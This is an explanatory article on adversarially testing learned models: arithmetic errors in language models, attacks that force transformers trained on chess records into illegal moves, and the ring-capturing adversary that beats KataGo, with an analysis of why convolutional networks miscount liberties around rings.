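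Another experiment made it easier for the models to attend to the right digits by prompting them to turn each number into a polynomial. For example, 345 becomes $3x^2 + 4x + 5$, which labels each digit with its position. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. A model that lacked the concept of multiplication would be unlikely to gain so much from labels, so this is some of the paper's best evidence that the difficulty lies in carrying out the multiplication.

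The good fit is weaker evidence, because accuracy falls smoothly with length under many explanations, and a curve with two adjustable parameters can follow many smooth declines. The researchers say that a version in which the noise grows more slowly with length fits about as well. More importantly, averaging over random problems of the same length hides any pattern in the errors. The adder that checks five columns also gets worse as numbers get longer, because there are more places for a long run of nines, but all its errors have the same cause.

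In Bie and colleagues' results on long addition, several models instead seemed to slip independently at columns near the threshold for carrying. Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant, independent chance of error per output token didn't fit their data. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so both findings could hold for the models tested. To compare the explanations, a tester could keep the length fixed at 60 digits, vary the number of columns that sum to nine, and submit every problem several times. If errors are noise that depends only on length, accuracy should stay the same throughout. If models slip at carries, accuracy should fall as such columns become more common, and the failures should differ between attempts. If models use a fixed shortcut, the same problems should fail every time.

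Both studies tested models from 2025, which much stronger models have since replaced. The lengths at which the 2025 models failed are a poor guide to the lengths at which models of late 2026 fail without tools.

When a model can use tools, a correct sum is evidence about the model and its tools together. Raju and Netrapalli note that language models can easily write code to solve all of these tasks. A short Python program adds numbers of hundreds of digits exactly, so a model that can run code only has to recognise that it should, and copy the numbers correctly. It can still make mistakes in copying. All three models became less accurate at reversing lists as the lists got longer, even though that task involves no arithmetic. To find out whether the model itself has a general method for addition, the tester has to turn the tools off.

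## Forcing illegal moves from models trained on chess games

The rules of chess are more complicated than those of addition, but a short program can still check whether a move is legal. A transformer trained on chess records receives only sequences of moves, such as "e2e4" for a move from square e2 to square e4, and never the board itself. To avoid illegal moves in every game, it has to keep track of where the pieces are, or do something equivalent. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether such models have learned the rules by building adversaries that play against them.

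### Soundness

Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the model's choice. The model is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal sequence } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

The condition at the end leaves out finished games, where no legal move exists.

A sound model produces only legal moves, but it doesn't have to know all of them. A model that never castles (a special move with the king and a rook) can be sound, but it still has to track where the pieces go when its opponent castles. Balogh and Jelasity require only soundness because earlier theoretical work shows that a model can't in general learn exactly which move sequences are legal from examples alone. Learning to produce only legal sequences is possible under reasonable assumptions.

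Soundness also depends on how the model turns its probabilities into a move. In the main experiments, the model always picks the most probable continuation, so anyone can reproduce a failure.

### The attack

The adversary plays White and the model plays Black. The strongest version of the attack repeats these steps:

1. List all legal moves for White.
2. For each one, run the model and find the illegal reply to which it gives the highest probability.
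3. Play the move for which that probability is highest.
4. Let the model reply. The attack succeeds if the reply is illegal. Otherwise, return to step 1.

In symbols, the adversary plays

$$a^* = \underset{a \,\in\, W(s)}{\arg\max}\; \max_{b \,\notin\, W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

where $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability the model gives to reply $b$ after the sequence $s$ and White's move $a$. Suppose the likeliest illegal reply has a probability of 2% after one White move and 15% after another. The adversary plays the second. The model may well answer legally, but the adversary then looks for a still worse position from there. This is a greedy search with a score that can rise before the victim fails. It needs the model's probabilities but not its weights.

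### The 24 models

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each model has 86 million parameters and uses the design of GPT-2, an early language model. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games that Stockfish played as White against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

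The ordinary objective is to predict the next token in the record. Most moves consist of two tokens, the starting square and the destination. A second objective, called the probability distribution objective, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all the pieces that can move, and then over all the squares the chosen piece can reach. This teaches the rules more directly, because records of good games don't help a model distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones. The other two objectives combine each of these with reporting the board through a probe, a simple classifier that reads the position from the model's internal state.

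For each model, the researchers took 1,000 different ten-move openings from its training data, and the adversary started playing after each opening.

### Legal on test games, illegal under attack

The models trained on the Stockfish games, the Lichess games and the 10 million random games chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in games they had not seen. Yet the strongest attack forced most of the 24 models into an illegal move in nearly every game. It succeeded at least 97% of the time against each of the twelve models trained on random games.

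One of these models, trained on 10 million random games with the ordinary objective, chose a legal move 99.86% of the time. If its errors occurred independently, about 13% of games of average length (97 moves) would contain an illegal move. Under attack, it made an illegal move in 97% of games.

In about half of the successful attacks against this model, it declared the game over while legal moves remained, which also counts as a failure. A model trained on human games could copy this habit from its data, since about 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because someone resigns. But this model trained on random games, none of which ended in resignation or an agreed draw, so its false endings are genuine errors. They are weaker evidence than illegal moves that the model loses track of the pieces. For most of the other models, illegal moves made up the large majority of failures.

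Balogh and Jelasity also sorted the errors by type. Trying to move from an empty square, or moving an opponent's piece, clearly shows that the model's representation of the board is wrong. The strongest attack caused more errors of other kinds than weaker attacks did. These errors, such as choosing a piece that can't move or sending one in a direction it can't go, could come from a wrong representation of the board or a badly learned rule. Models trained on random games made most of them with the king, while models trained on the Stockfish or Lichess games with the ordinary objective made most of them with pawns.

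### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already argued that checking one move at a time can hide severe problems. Their example is a game like Connect Four in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 disks high, its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions, because hardly any positions contain a full column.

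They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were possible. However, the models often failed to recognise that two routes reaching the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations. A model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this.

Vafa and colleagues also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other valid ones. Replacing 10% of the turns at random cut the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model from 99% to 8%. Replacing them with the turns to which the model assigned the lowest probability cut it to 6%. A model trained on random walks through the city handled both kinds of detour at this rate.

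### Five ways of choosing a move

Balogh and Jelasity turned the second kind of detour into a chess adversary that always plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They compared it with their strongest attack and three other ways of choosing White's moves. The table gives success rates against two models trained with the ordinary objective. The Lichess model appears twice because they also tested it in games that began with 60 random legal moves.

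| White plays the legal move that … | 10 million random games | Lichess, openings from training | Lichess, 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes an illegal reply most probable | 97% | about 39% | 86% |
| the model considers least likely (detour) | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
| the model considers most likely | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| makes the probe's reading of the board worst | 54% | about 6% | 25% |
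| comes up at random | 67% | 11% | 50% |

Detours did about as well as random moves against most of the models, and worse than random moves against the two in the table. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that most low-probability moves are essentially random to the model. Such moves lead to unusual positions, but the adversary doesn't check whether the model is close to making an illegal move in them. The result depends partly on how the model picks its moves. When the model trained on 10 million random games sampled from its four most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one, detours forced an illegal move 94% of the time, compared with 70% for random moves.

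The Lichess model shows how a weak attack can make a model look sound. Detours alone made it fail in about 7% of games, while the strongest attack made it fail in about 39%. The 39% is only a lower bound on how often a search can succeed, since a variant that maximises the total probability of all illegal replies, instead of the probability of the most likely one, succeeded in 48% of games.

Without an adversary, the Lichess model failed in 43% of games when it continued the opening by playing both sides. In many of these failures, the model probably ended the game too early. When White played the legal moves the model rated most likely, the model wrongly ended the game in 21% of games and made an illegal move in only 3%.

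### Why the Lichess model looked sound

The strongest attack was least effective against models trained on the Stockfish or Lichess games with the ordinary objective, with or without a probe. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these models had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones. If so, the models would concentrate their probability on a few sensible moves and tend to steer games back towards familiar positions.

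To test this, the researchers started games with random legal moves that were not in the training data. The strongest attack's success rate against the Lichess model rose from about 39% to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. They conclude that the model hasn't captured the abstract rules of movement.

These openings differ in length as well as familiarity, and the model might also do worse later in a game. Human openings of 60 moves would have been a useful control. Walker and Lyons (2026) controlled for length in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, a study of other models. They trained several kinds of network on 10 million Lichess games to output the complete position after every move, then compared human games with random legal games cut to the same lengths. Their largest networks got the whole position right 99.95% to 99.99% of the time in human games, but 96.6% to 99.0% of the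 time in random ones, so unfamiliar play lowers accuracy even at equal length. Longer games can lower it further. One of these networks fell from 98.7% on the shortened random games to 61.2% on the full ones.

Walker and Lyons provide independent evidence of the same weakness, but they did not replicate the attack. They gave their networks the true position during training, and no adversary chose the moves.

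The Lichess model's skill may also have protected it by shortening its games. Against random moves, its games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with about 132 for the Lichess model trained with the probability distribution objective, which treats good and bad moves alike. A model that plays well probably checkmates a weak opponent early, so the adversary gets fewer chances to force an illegal move.

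### Games longer than the training games

Many models suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. The effect was strongest in models trained on large datasets with the probability distribution objective. The Lichess model trained this way chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on test games, yet it failed in 91% of games against random moves.

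Success rates are therefore a poor way to compare objectives. When models were trained on 10 million random games, the strongest attack succeeded 97% of the time against the model trained with the ordinary objective and 99% against the one trained with the probability distribution objective. But the second model was harder to break, since games against it lasted 81 moves on average after the opening, compared with 52 for the first.

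Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the models don't use an abstract representation of the board that is independent of game length. The collapse does show that the models' method doesn't work for all legal chess games, but it is weaker evidence about what they do in shorter games. GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers to represent each place in a sequence, and training on games of up to 150 moves never adjusts the numbers for later places. A model that tracked the board perfectly up to move 150 could still break down when it received these untrained inputs.

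Results with LLaMA, another model design, fit this explanation. LLaMA encodes places in a sequence without learning a separate set of numbers for each one. The LLaMA models also had trouble around the 150-move mark, but some could still choose legal moves beyond it.

### Whether the models use the board

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether a model chooses its moves using the board that a probe can often read from its internal state. If it does, an adversary that confuses the probe should cause many illegal moves, and training the model and probe together should make the model sounder. They found that the attack on the probe was usually weak and that joint training had a negligible effect on soundness.

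The jointly trained probes on the large datasets identified almost every square correctly in test games. The probe attack could still make the Lichess model with such a probe and the ordinary objective choose illegal moves. In 98% of these cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the move.

The researchers also calculated how the model's final internal state would have to change to improve move prediction, and how it would have to change to improve reading the board. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so improving one task would do little for the other. The researchers conclude that the extracted boards have no causal role in most of the models' predictions.

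That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the probes read only the last layer. A model could use board information in earlier layers to work out its move, and keep a copy in the last layer that no longer affects the choice. A more direct test would be to change the board information in those earlier layers and check whether the move changes. Earlier studies of models trained on the board game Othello argued that such probes have a causal connection to the model's moves.

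### Other model designs

Balogh and Jelasity say their main limitation is that they relied on one architecture, GPT-2. They partly address this in an appendix by repeating the main experiment with 24 LLaMA models, which were even less sound. The strongest attack succeeded in 66% of games against the LLaMA model trained on Lichess games with the ordinary objective, compared with about 39% against its GPT-2 counterpart.

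Both designs are transformers, so the results may not apply to recurrent networks. In Walker and Lyons's experiments, recurrent networks tracked the board much better than transformers at the two smallest sizes, but they still made more errors in random games than in human ones. Balogh and Jelasity have released their 48 models in *chess-models* (2026), so other researchers can try stronger attacks on them.

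## Training an opponent to beat a superhuman Go program

An adversary can expose a chess model by looking one move ahead, because a single illegal move shows that the model has not fully learned the rules. A Go program chooses only among legal moves, and one weak move may not decide the game, so an adversary has to steer KataGo into a losing position over many moves. Wang and colleagues trained another Go program to do this, without specifying which weakness it should look for.

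### Learning from games against a fixed opponent

KataGo normally learns by playing itself. Wang and colleagues kept most of its training method but had their adversary play against a frozen copy of KataGo, a method they call victim-play. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

The adversary's network started with random weights. The threat model ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and the researchers also expected that training from scratch would encourage exploration instead of producing a slightly stronger ordinary player. The network was small and needed about 2% as much computation per position as KataGo's strongest network.

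A beginner loses almost every game against a superhuman program, so it learns very little from wins and losses alone. KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point on the board, and these predictions provide useful feedback even in lost games.

The researchers also made the opponent easier at first. KataGo's developers have released networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early one playing without search. Each time the adversary's win rate passed 50%, it moved on to a later network. For the adversary that captures rings, the researchers then gradually increased the strongest network's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, and raised the required win rate to 75%.

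### A tree search that predicts KataGo's mistakes

An ordinary tree search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself would, so it can miss the moves that an adversary needs. Suppose a move wins unless KataGo defends immediately. A search based on sensible replies will give the move a low value, but if KataGo would defend only 2% of the time, the move wins 98% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' search, adversarial MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search), therefore treats the two players differently. When it is KataGo's turn in an imagined line of play, the search runs KataGo's policy network and draws a reply at random according to its probabilities. When it is the adversary's turn, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

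$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}$$

where $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the probability the adversary's own policy network gives to $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of positions examined after $c$, and $N$ is the number examined after all moves from the current position. These averages and counts leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the search favours moves it has hardly tried.

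For example, let $\alpha = 1$ and $N = 100$. A move with an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 and 80 positions examined scores 0.57. Another move, with an average of 0.4, a probability of 0.3 and only 10 positions examined, scores 0.67, so the search tries it next.

Sampling replies from the policy network predicts KataGo well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. The researchers also built a recursive version that simulates KataGo's search for each reply. This is more accurate, but a full simulation multiplies the compute required by KataGo's number of visits, so the main results use the policy-network version.

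### A similar method for measuring the worst case

Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Alberta developed a similar method at about the same time. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, wanted to estimate how badly a program does against the opponent best suited to beating it. That opponent's strategy is called a best response. The exploitability of a strategy $\pi$ is

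$$u(b(\pi), \pi) - v^*$$

where $u(b(\pi), \pi)$ is the average result that a best response $b(\pi)$ achieves against $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the average result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v^*$ is 0. If a player picks rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the best response is always to pick paper, which wins 0.25 per round on average. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25.

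Nobody can compute a best response in Go, but any trained opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability, because no opponent does better than a best response. Timbers and colleagues freeze the program they are attacking and use its policy network to predict its replies. In small games where the exact exploitability is known, their method measured about 95% to 99.9% of it for players that approximated optimal play.

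In Go, researchers attacked two versions of AlphaZero that simulated 800 lines per move. The stronger version won about three quarters of its games against the weaker one, but it lost to the trained opponent in roughly 40% of games, compared with roughly 20% for the weaker version. Two programs are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a stronger program can be easier to exploit.

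Timbers and colleagues report that training the opponent first against AlphaZero with a single simulation, then working up to 800, raised its success rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the same graph, give 90% without search and 65% at 800 simulations, so the lower figure is safer for AlphaZero with search. This AlphaZero's strength is also unclear, because the program is proprietary and had never played a person or KataGo. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly superhuman. KataGo is public, so anyone can check the attacks on it.

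### Winning because KataGo passes

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. It scattered stones in KataGo's territory and won when KataGo passed too early. Its own points came from one corner that it kept free of KataGo's stones.

Training this adversary took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. When KataGo played without search, it also lost 45% of its games to a hand-written program that played White and placed stones at random as close to the edge as possible. A little search made KataGo much harder to beat. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost about 15% of its games to the trained adversary, and with 32 or more, the adversary could no longer exploit it.

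KataGo's predictions are further evidence that these losses were more than a scoring technicality. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move in those games, one move before the end, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 135 points but lost by 86. The network receives the scoring rules as an input, so these predictions were wrong under the rules it had been given. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so they weren't inherently hard to predict.

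Even so, KataGo may have passed too early without misjudging which stones were alive. It trained under many different scoring rules, and David Wu estimated that the rules used in these games accounted for between a few percent and 20% of its training data.

### The patch and the weakness it added

The researchers blocked this exploit by patching KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory enclosed by its own groups that the opponent couldn't capture even with unlimited moves in a row. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patch made KataGo only slightly weaker. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

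However, the patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should avoid playing there. The patched program sometimes had to because it wasn't allowed to pass. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network's weights, learned to win by setting up these standoffs. It lost to unpatched KataGo. A win against the patched program might therefore depend on a flaw in the patch, so the researchers needed to test any new attack on the original program too.

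### Capturing a ring

A new adversary, trained from scratch against the patched program, eventually learned the ring exploit. A Go expert on the team examined games from throughout its training. Early on, the adversary won by capturing groups without a clear strategy. About 40% of the way through, it was getting KataGo to build large groups with few liberties, which it then captured. Halfway through, most of its attacks targeted large rings, which the researchers call cyclic groups.

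The adversary places some of its own stones inside the ring and surrounds the ring from outside. The simplified position below shows the final step. KataGo plays Black (B) and the adversary plays White (W). Dots and the letter a mark empty points.

```
  . . . . . . . . .
  . W W W W W W W .
  . W B B B B B W .
  . W B W W W B W .
  . W B W . W B W .
  . W B W W W B W .
  . W B B B B B W .
  . W W W a W W W .
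  . . . . . . . . .
```

The black ring has one liberty left, at a. If it is White's turn, White plays there and captures all 16 black stones. If it is Black's turn, Black can play in the centre, the last liberty of the eight white stones inside, and capture them instead. The attack works only if KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring.

### One game from start to finish

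In one game that the expert analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the passing patch. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. A strong human player would also have had a large advantage from that position.

At move 20, the adversary began a small group that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, it mostly played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects this helped later, because KataGo is more likely to ignore moves in areas where it is already strong.

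At move 74, the adversary started using its apparently dead stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left, which had formed a ring cut off from the rest of KataGo's stones. Surrounding them took about a hundred moves.

At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a straightforward move, and would then have won by a huge margin. The expert thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo couldn't recover.

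In these games, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

The adversary gives up so much of the board that the result depends almost entirely on whether it captures the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows ten sample games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. Since it captures the ring during play, its wins don't depend on how dead stones are scored.

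### Win rates with more search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The results against the unpatched program show that the attack doesn't depend on the patch. The matches in which KataGo searched are also more informative than the perfect scores from matches in which only the adversary did. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

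The results at the highest search levels are imprecise because they come from only 50 games each. The 72% figure is compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% could be chance. The broader trend is clearer, and more search helps KataGo find the right move. The expert examined ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

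However, the final adversary, which had trained against deeper search, set longer traps. In the games it won against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the games the earlier version won against KataGo at much less search. When the researchers gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

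These win rates may underestimate how vulnerable KataGo was, because the adversary made mistakes. It lost 9 of 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits, but had reached a winning position in five of those losses. In all five, the recursive search found the winning move when it simulated enough of KataGo's search. This took only ten simulated visits in two cases, but 100,000 in another.

Training the ring-capturing adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor. That is about 14% of the researchers' estimate of KataGo's training computation, which is meant to be a lower bound, so the true share may be smaller. The adversary played only about 1 million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but games against an opponent that searches deeply take a lot of computation. A version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation already won 94% of games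 against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

### Other programs and human players

The researchers also tested the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These are low rates based on few wins, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs at the settings used. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so the results don't show how well an adversary trained against either program would do.

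Human players gave stronger evidence that the weakness is widespread. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and used its strategy himself, without a computer's help during play. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available there at the time, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

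He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game. A professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat any person or program. The handicap stones made it harder to set up the group inside the ring, but the bot failed to exploit gaps in the group surrounding the ring, lost the ring and resigned.

Other people have since used the strategy against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the exploit probably doesn't depend on a particular sequence of moves or some imperceptible detail of the board. A person can describe the plan in a few sentences and adapt it to each game.

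Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, as the non-transitivity test requires. It also became less successful against one of KataGo's weak early networks as its attack on the later ones improved. According to the expert, this is because the early network, much like a human beginner, makes many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, and some happen to save the group under attack.

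## Working out which concept the Go programs lack

KataGo loses these games because it lets the adversary capture a large ring of its stones, but a lost game of some 300 moves fits several explanations. The network may overestimate how many liberties the ring has, or it may wrongly treat the enemy stones inside the ring as dead. It may have trouble with any large group, whatever its shape. Or the network may be roughly right while the search stops too early. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to reduce the failure to a small position, change one feature at a time, and check whether the resulting hypothesis holds on new positions.

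### Shrinking the failure

To shrink a failing input, the tester removes one part of it, gets the new correct answer from the oracle, and runs the model again. The tester leaves the part out if the model still fails and puts it back if the model succeeds. The tester stops when removing any one remaining part would make the failure disappear.

For example, the adder that checks five columns fails on 1,234,999,999 + 1,111,000,001. Replacing digits with zeros one at a time reduces this to 999,999 + 1, for which the network gives 0. Replacing any remaining nonzero digit with a zero makes the network's answer correct. The reduced problem has only one carry and five columns that sum to nine, which is close to a description of the cause.

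A good way to start analyzing a lost Go game is to find the last position where KataGo could still have won and evaluate it with the network alone, without search. If that evaluation is badly wrong, the error comes from the network, and a shallow search has at most failed to correct it.

Removing stones is riskier than removing digits, because a nearly empty board with one surrounded ring is unlike anything in the training games, and the network might misjudge it just because it is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues therefore studied positions from real games as well as a simple one they built by hand, and found the same error in both. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which a different program misjudged a ring. The error can therefore occur without a full-sized board or a complicated fight elsewhere.

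### Changing one stone

A shrunken position still has several features that could cause the error. A minimal pair isolates one of them. The ring from the previous section can be broken by changing the colour of one corner stone:

```
     ring intact              ring broken

  . . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . .
  . W W W W W W W .        . W W W W W W W .
  . W B B B B B W .        . W W B B B B W .
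  . W B W W W B W .        . W B W W W B W .
  . W B W . W B W .        . W B W . W B W .
  . W B W W W B W .        . W B W W W B W .
  . W B B B B B W .        . W B B B B B W .
  . W W W a W W W .        . W W W a W W W .
  . . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . .
```

On the right, the black stones form a chain whose two ends touch only diagonally, so the group no longer links back to itself. The white stones inside are still cut off from the white stones outside, because they also touch only diagonally. Black still has one liberty, at a, and each player's best move is the same as before. A program that judges the two boards very differently must be wrong about at least one of them. This pair only illustrates the method and doesn't come from an experiment.

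Wang and colleagues made such pairs by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving one stone a single space. In their hand-built pair, the change doesn't affect the score, any group's liberties, which groups live, or the best next moves. In a pair from a real game, it changes the score by at most one point. But many versions of KataGo's network gave the two boards in each of these pairs very different evaluations.

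David Wu had made similar edits to many positions that the adversary exploits. He attributed the weakness to rings, and he described the edits in the forum thread *Go has been un-solved*, in reply to an objection that rings couldn't fully explain it because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu answered that this was evidence for his view. The error went away when he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, and it remained when he left the ring intact, whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside.

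These edits also count against the idea that KataGo wrongly treats the inner group as dead. That group is just as surrounded after the ring is broken, yet KataGo then evaluates the position correctly. Programs also struggle with long capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, but the edits count against that explanation too, because breaking the ring leaves the race in place.

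KataGo also has some trouble with other large groups. Before the adversary settled on rings, most of the large groups it captured weren't rings. But at that stage the adversary won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, so rings are the only misjudged shape that a moderate amount of search does little to help with.

### Counting around a ring

Wu's hypothesis concerns how a convolutional network, the type KataGo uses, moves information across the board. Each layer updates every point using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. Because each layer has its own weights, the network has to learn every step separately.

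He suggests that the network learns to pass partial counts along connected stones. If a stone receives a count of three liberties from the stones to its east and touches one more liberty itself, it passes a count of four to the west. Counts also travel the other way, and each stone adds the counts it receives from all sides to its own liberties.

For stones in a row, let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties that stone $i$ touches, and let $R_i(t)$ and $L_i(t)$ be the counts that have reached it from the left and right after $t$ steps. Both start at zero. Then

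$$R_i(t+1) = \ell_{i-1} + R_{i-1}(t), \qquad L_i(t+1) = \ell_{i+1} + L_{i+1}(t),$$

and the stone's total is $\ell_i + R_i(t) + L_i(t)$. At the end of a row, nothing arrives from the missing neighbour. Once every liberty has reached every stone, the totals are correct and further steps leave them unchanged. The same works for a group that branches like a tree, because there is only one path between any two stones.

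Because a ring has no end, the counts keep going round it, and each stone adds the same liberties again. In a hypothetical ring of 20 stones that each touch one liberty of their own, the correct total is 20.

| Steps | Total at the end of a row | Total at any stone in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 19 | 20 | 39 |
| 30 | 20 | 61 |

After 30 steps, the total for a stone in the ring is 61, made up of its own liberty plus 30 from each direction. Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem, because the stone at the end of the row needs 19 steps to get the right total, and by then the total in the ring is almost twice what it should be.

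To count correctly on a ring, the network would have to keep track of where each liberty came from, or which part of the ring it had already counted. Wu expects this to take up more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, shouldn't cause trouble, because a few layers can recognise the whole shape and such rings appear in almost every game.

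The same method would also count eyes more than once. In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu describes it as walking along the group in every direction and adding up eyes or liberties until the stones run out, which never happens on a ring. Eyes may be the better test, because counting one eye twice should make a group in danger look permanently alive, whereas the effect of extra liberties depends on the surrounding groups.

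Focusing on eyes also helps explain why, under the hypothesis, KataGo's network would miscount liberties even though it receives information about them as an input. The literal number of liberties doesn't decide most fights. Wu points out that strong players care about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group, including any preparatory moves. For example, a group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the opponent must first protect the stone that fills one of them. The network has to work out this number of moves itself, and may do so by passing partial counts.

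Wu estimates that under 0.1% of games naturally produce a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A method that fails only on such rings would be right so often that training would do little to replace it.

He gave a probability of more than 70% to the broad version of this explanation, that the main cause is the way convolutional networks pass information, together with the lack of examples. This version doesn't require the network to use the exact counting method described above.

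### Predictions beyond the original games

If the explanation is right, other convolutional programs should make the same error, even though they learned from different games. Wu did find the error in three independent programs of this kind, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. But these programs also share a training method with KataGo, so the tests can't show which shared feature is responsible.

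The hypothesis is harder to apply to rings with a gap. In some of the games that Wang and colleagues' Go expert examined, KataGo misjudged a group that was one stone short of a complete ring. A method that passed counts only between touching stones would stop at the gap. However, Go players often treat stones as connected when the opponent can't separate them, and a strong network probably does something similar. If it passes counts across such connections, the hypothesis can still explain the error, but it's harder to predict exactly which edits will remove it.

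The hypothesis also predicts how the size of the error should vary, and checking this would test it more severely than finding more misjudged rings. A tester could build rings with no eyes, one eye and two eyes, all with the same number of liberties. Counting zero eyes repeatedly still gives zero, so the ring with one eye should show the clearest error. The tester could also lengthen the ring a few stones at a time while keeping its liberties and surroundings as similar as possible. If the error depended only on whether a ring was present, and not on its length or what there was to count, double counting would look less likely.

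### Looking inside the network

Minimal pairs also help find where in the network an error appears, because most of the calculation should be the same for both boards. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues studied has about 40 main layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19 by 19 grid of numbers, called activations, one for every point on the board.

The researchers ran the network without search on the intact and broken versions of a ring, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The two clearest, which they labelled M4 and K15, stood out in both the hand-built pair and the pair from a real game. These channels also differed, but more faintly, when the ring was safe. They did not stand out in a pair where the ring was already broken on both boards.

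On one board with a ring, the researchers compared the original network with a later version trained on such positions, and the comparison pointed to the same place. M4 and K15 again differed across the whole board. The two versions with this extra training also differed from the original much more than the other versions did, so ordinary further training is unlikely to explain the change.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause of the error, though they seem to be the most strongly affected. The versions trained on rings differed little from the original network up to about layer 11, but differed greatly from about layer 21.

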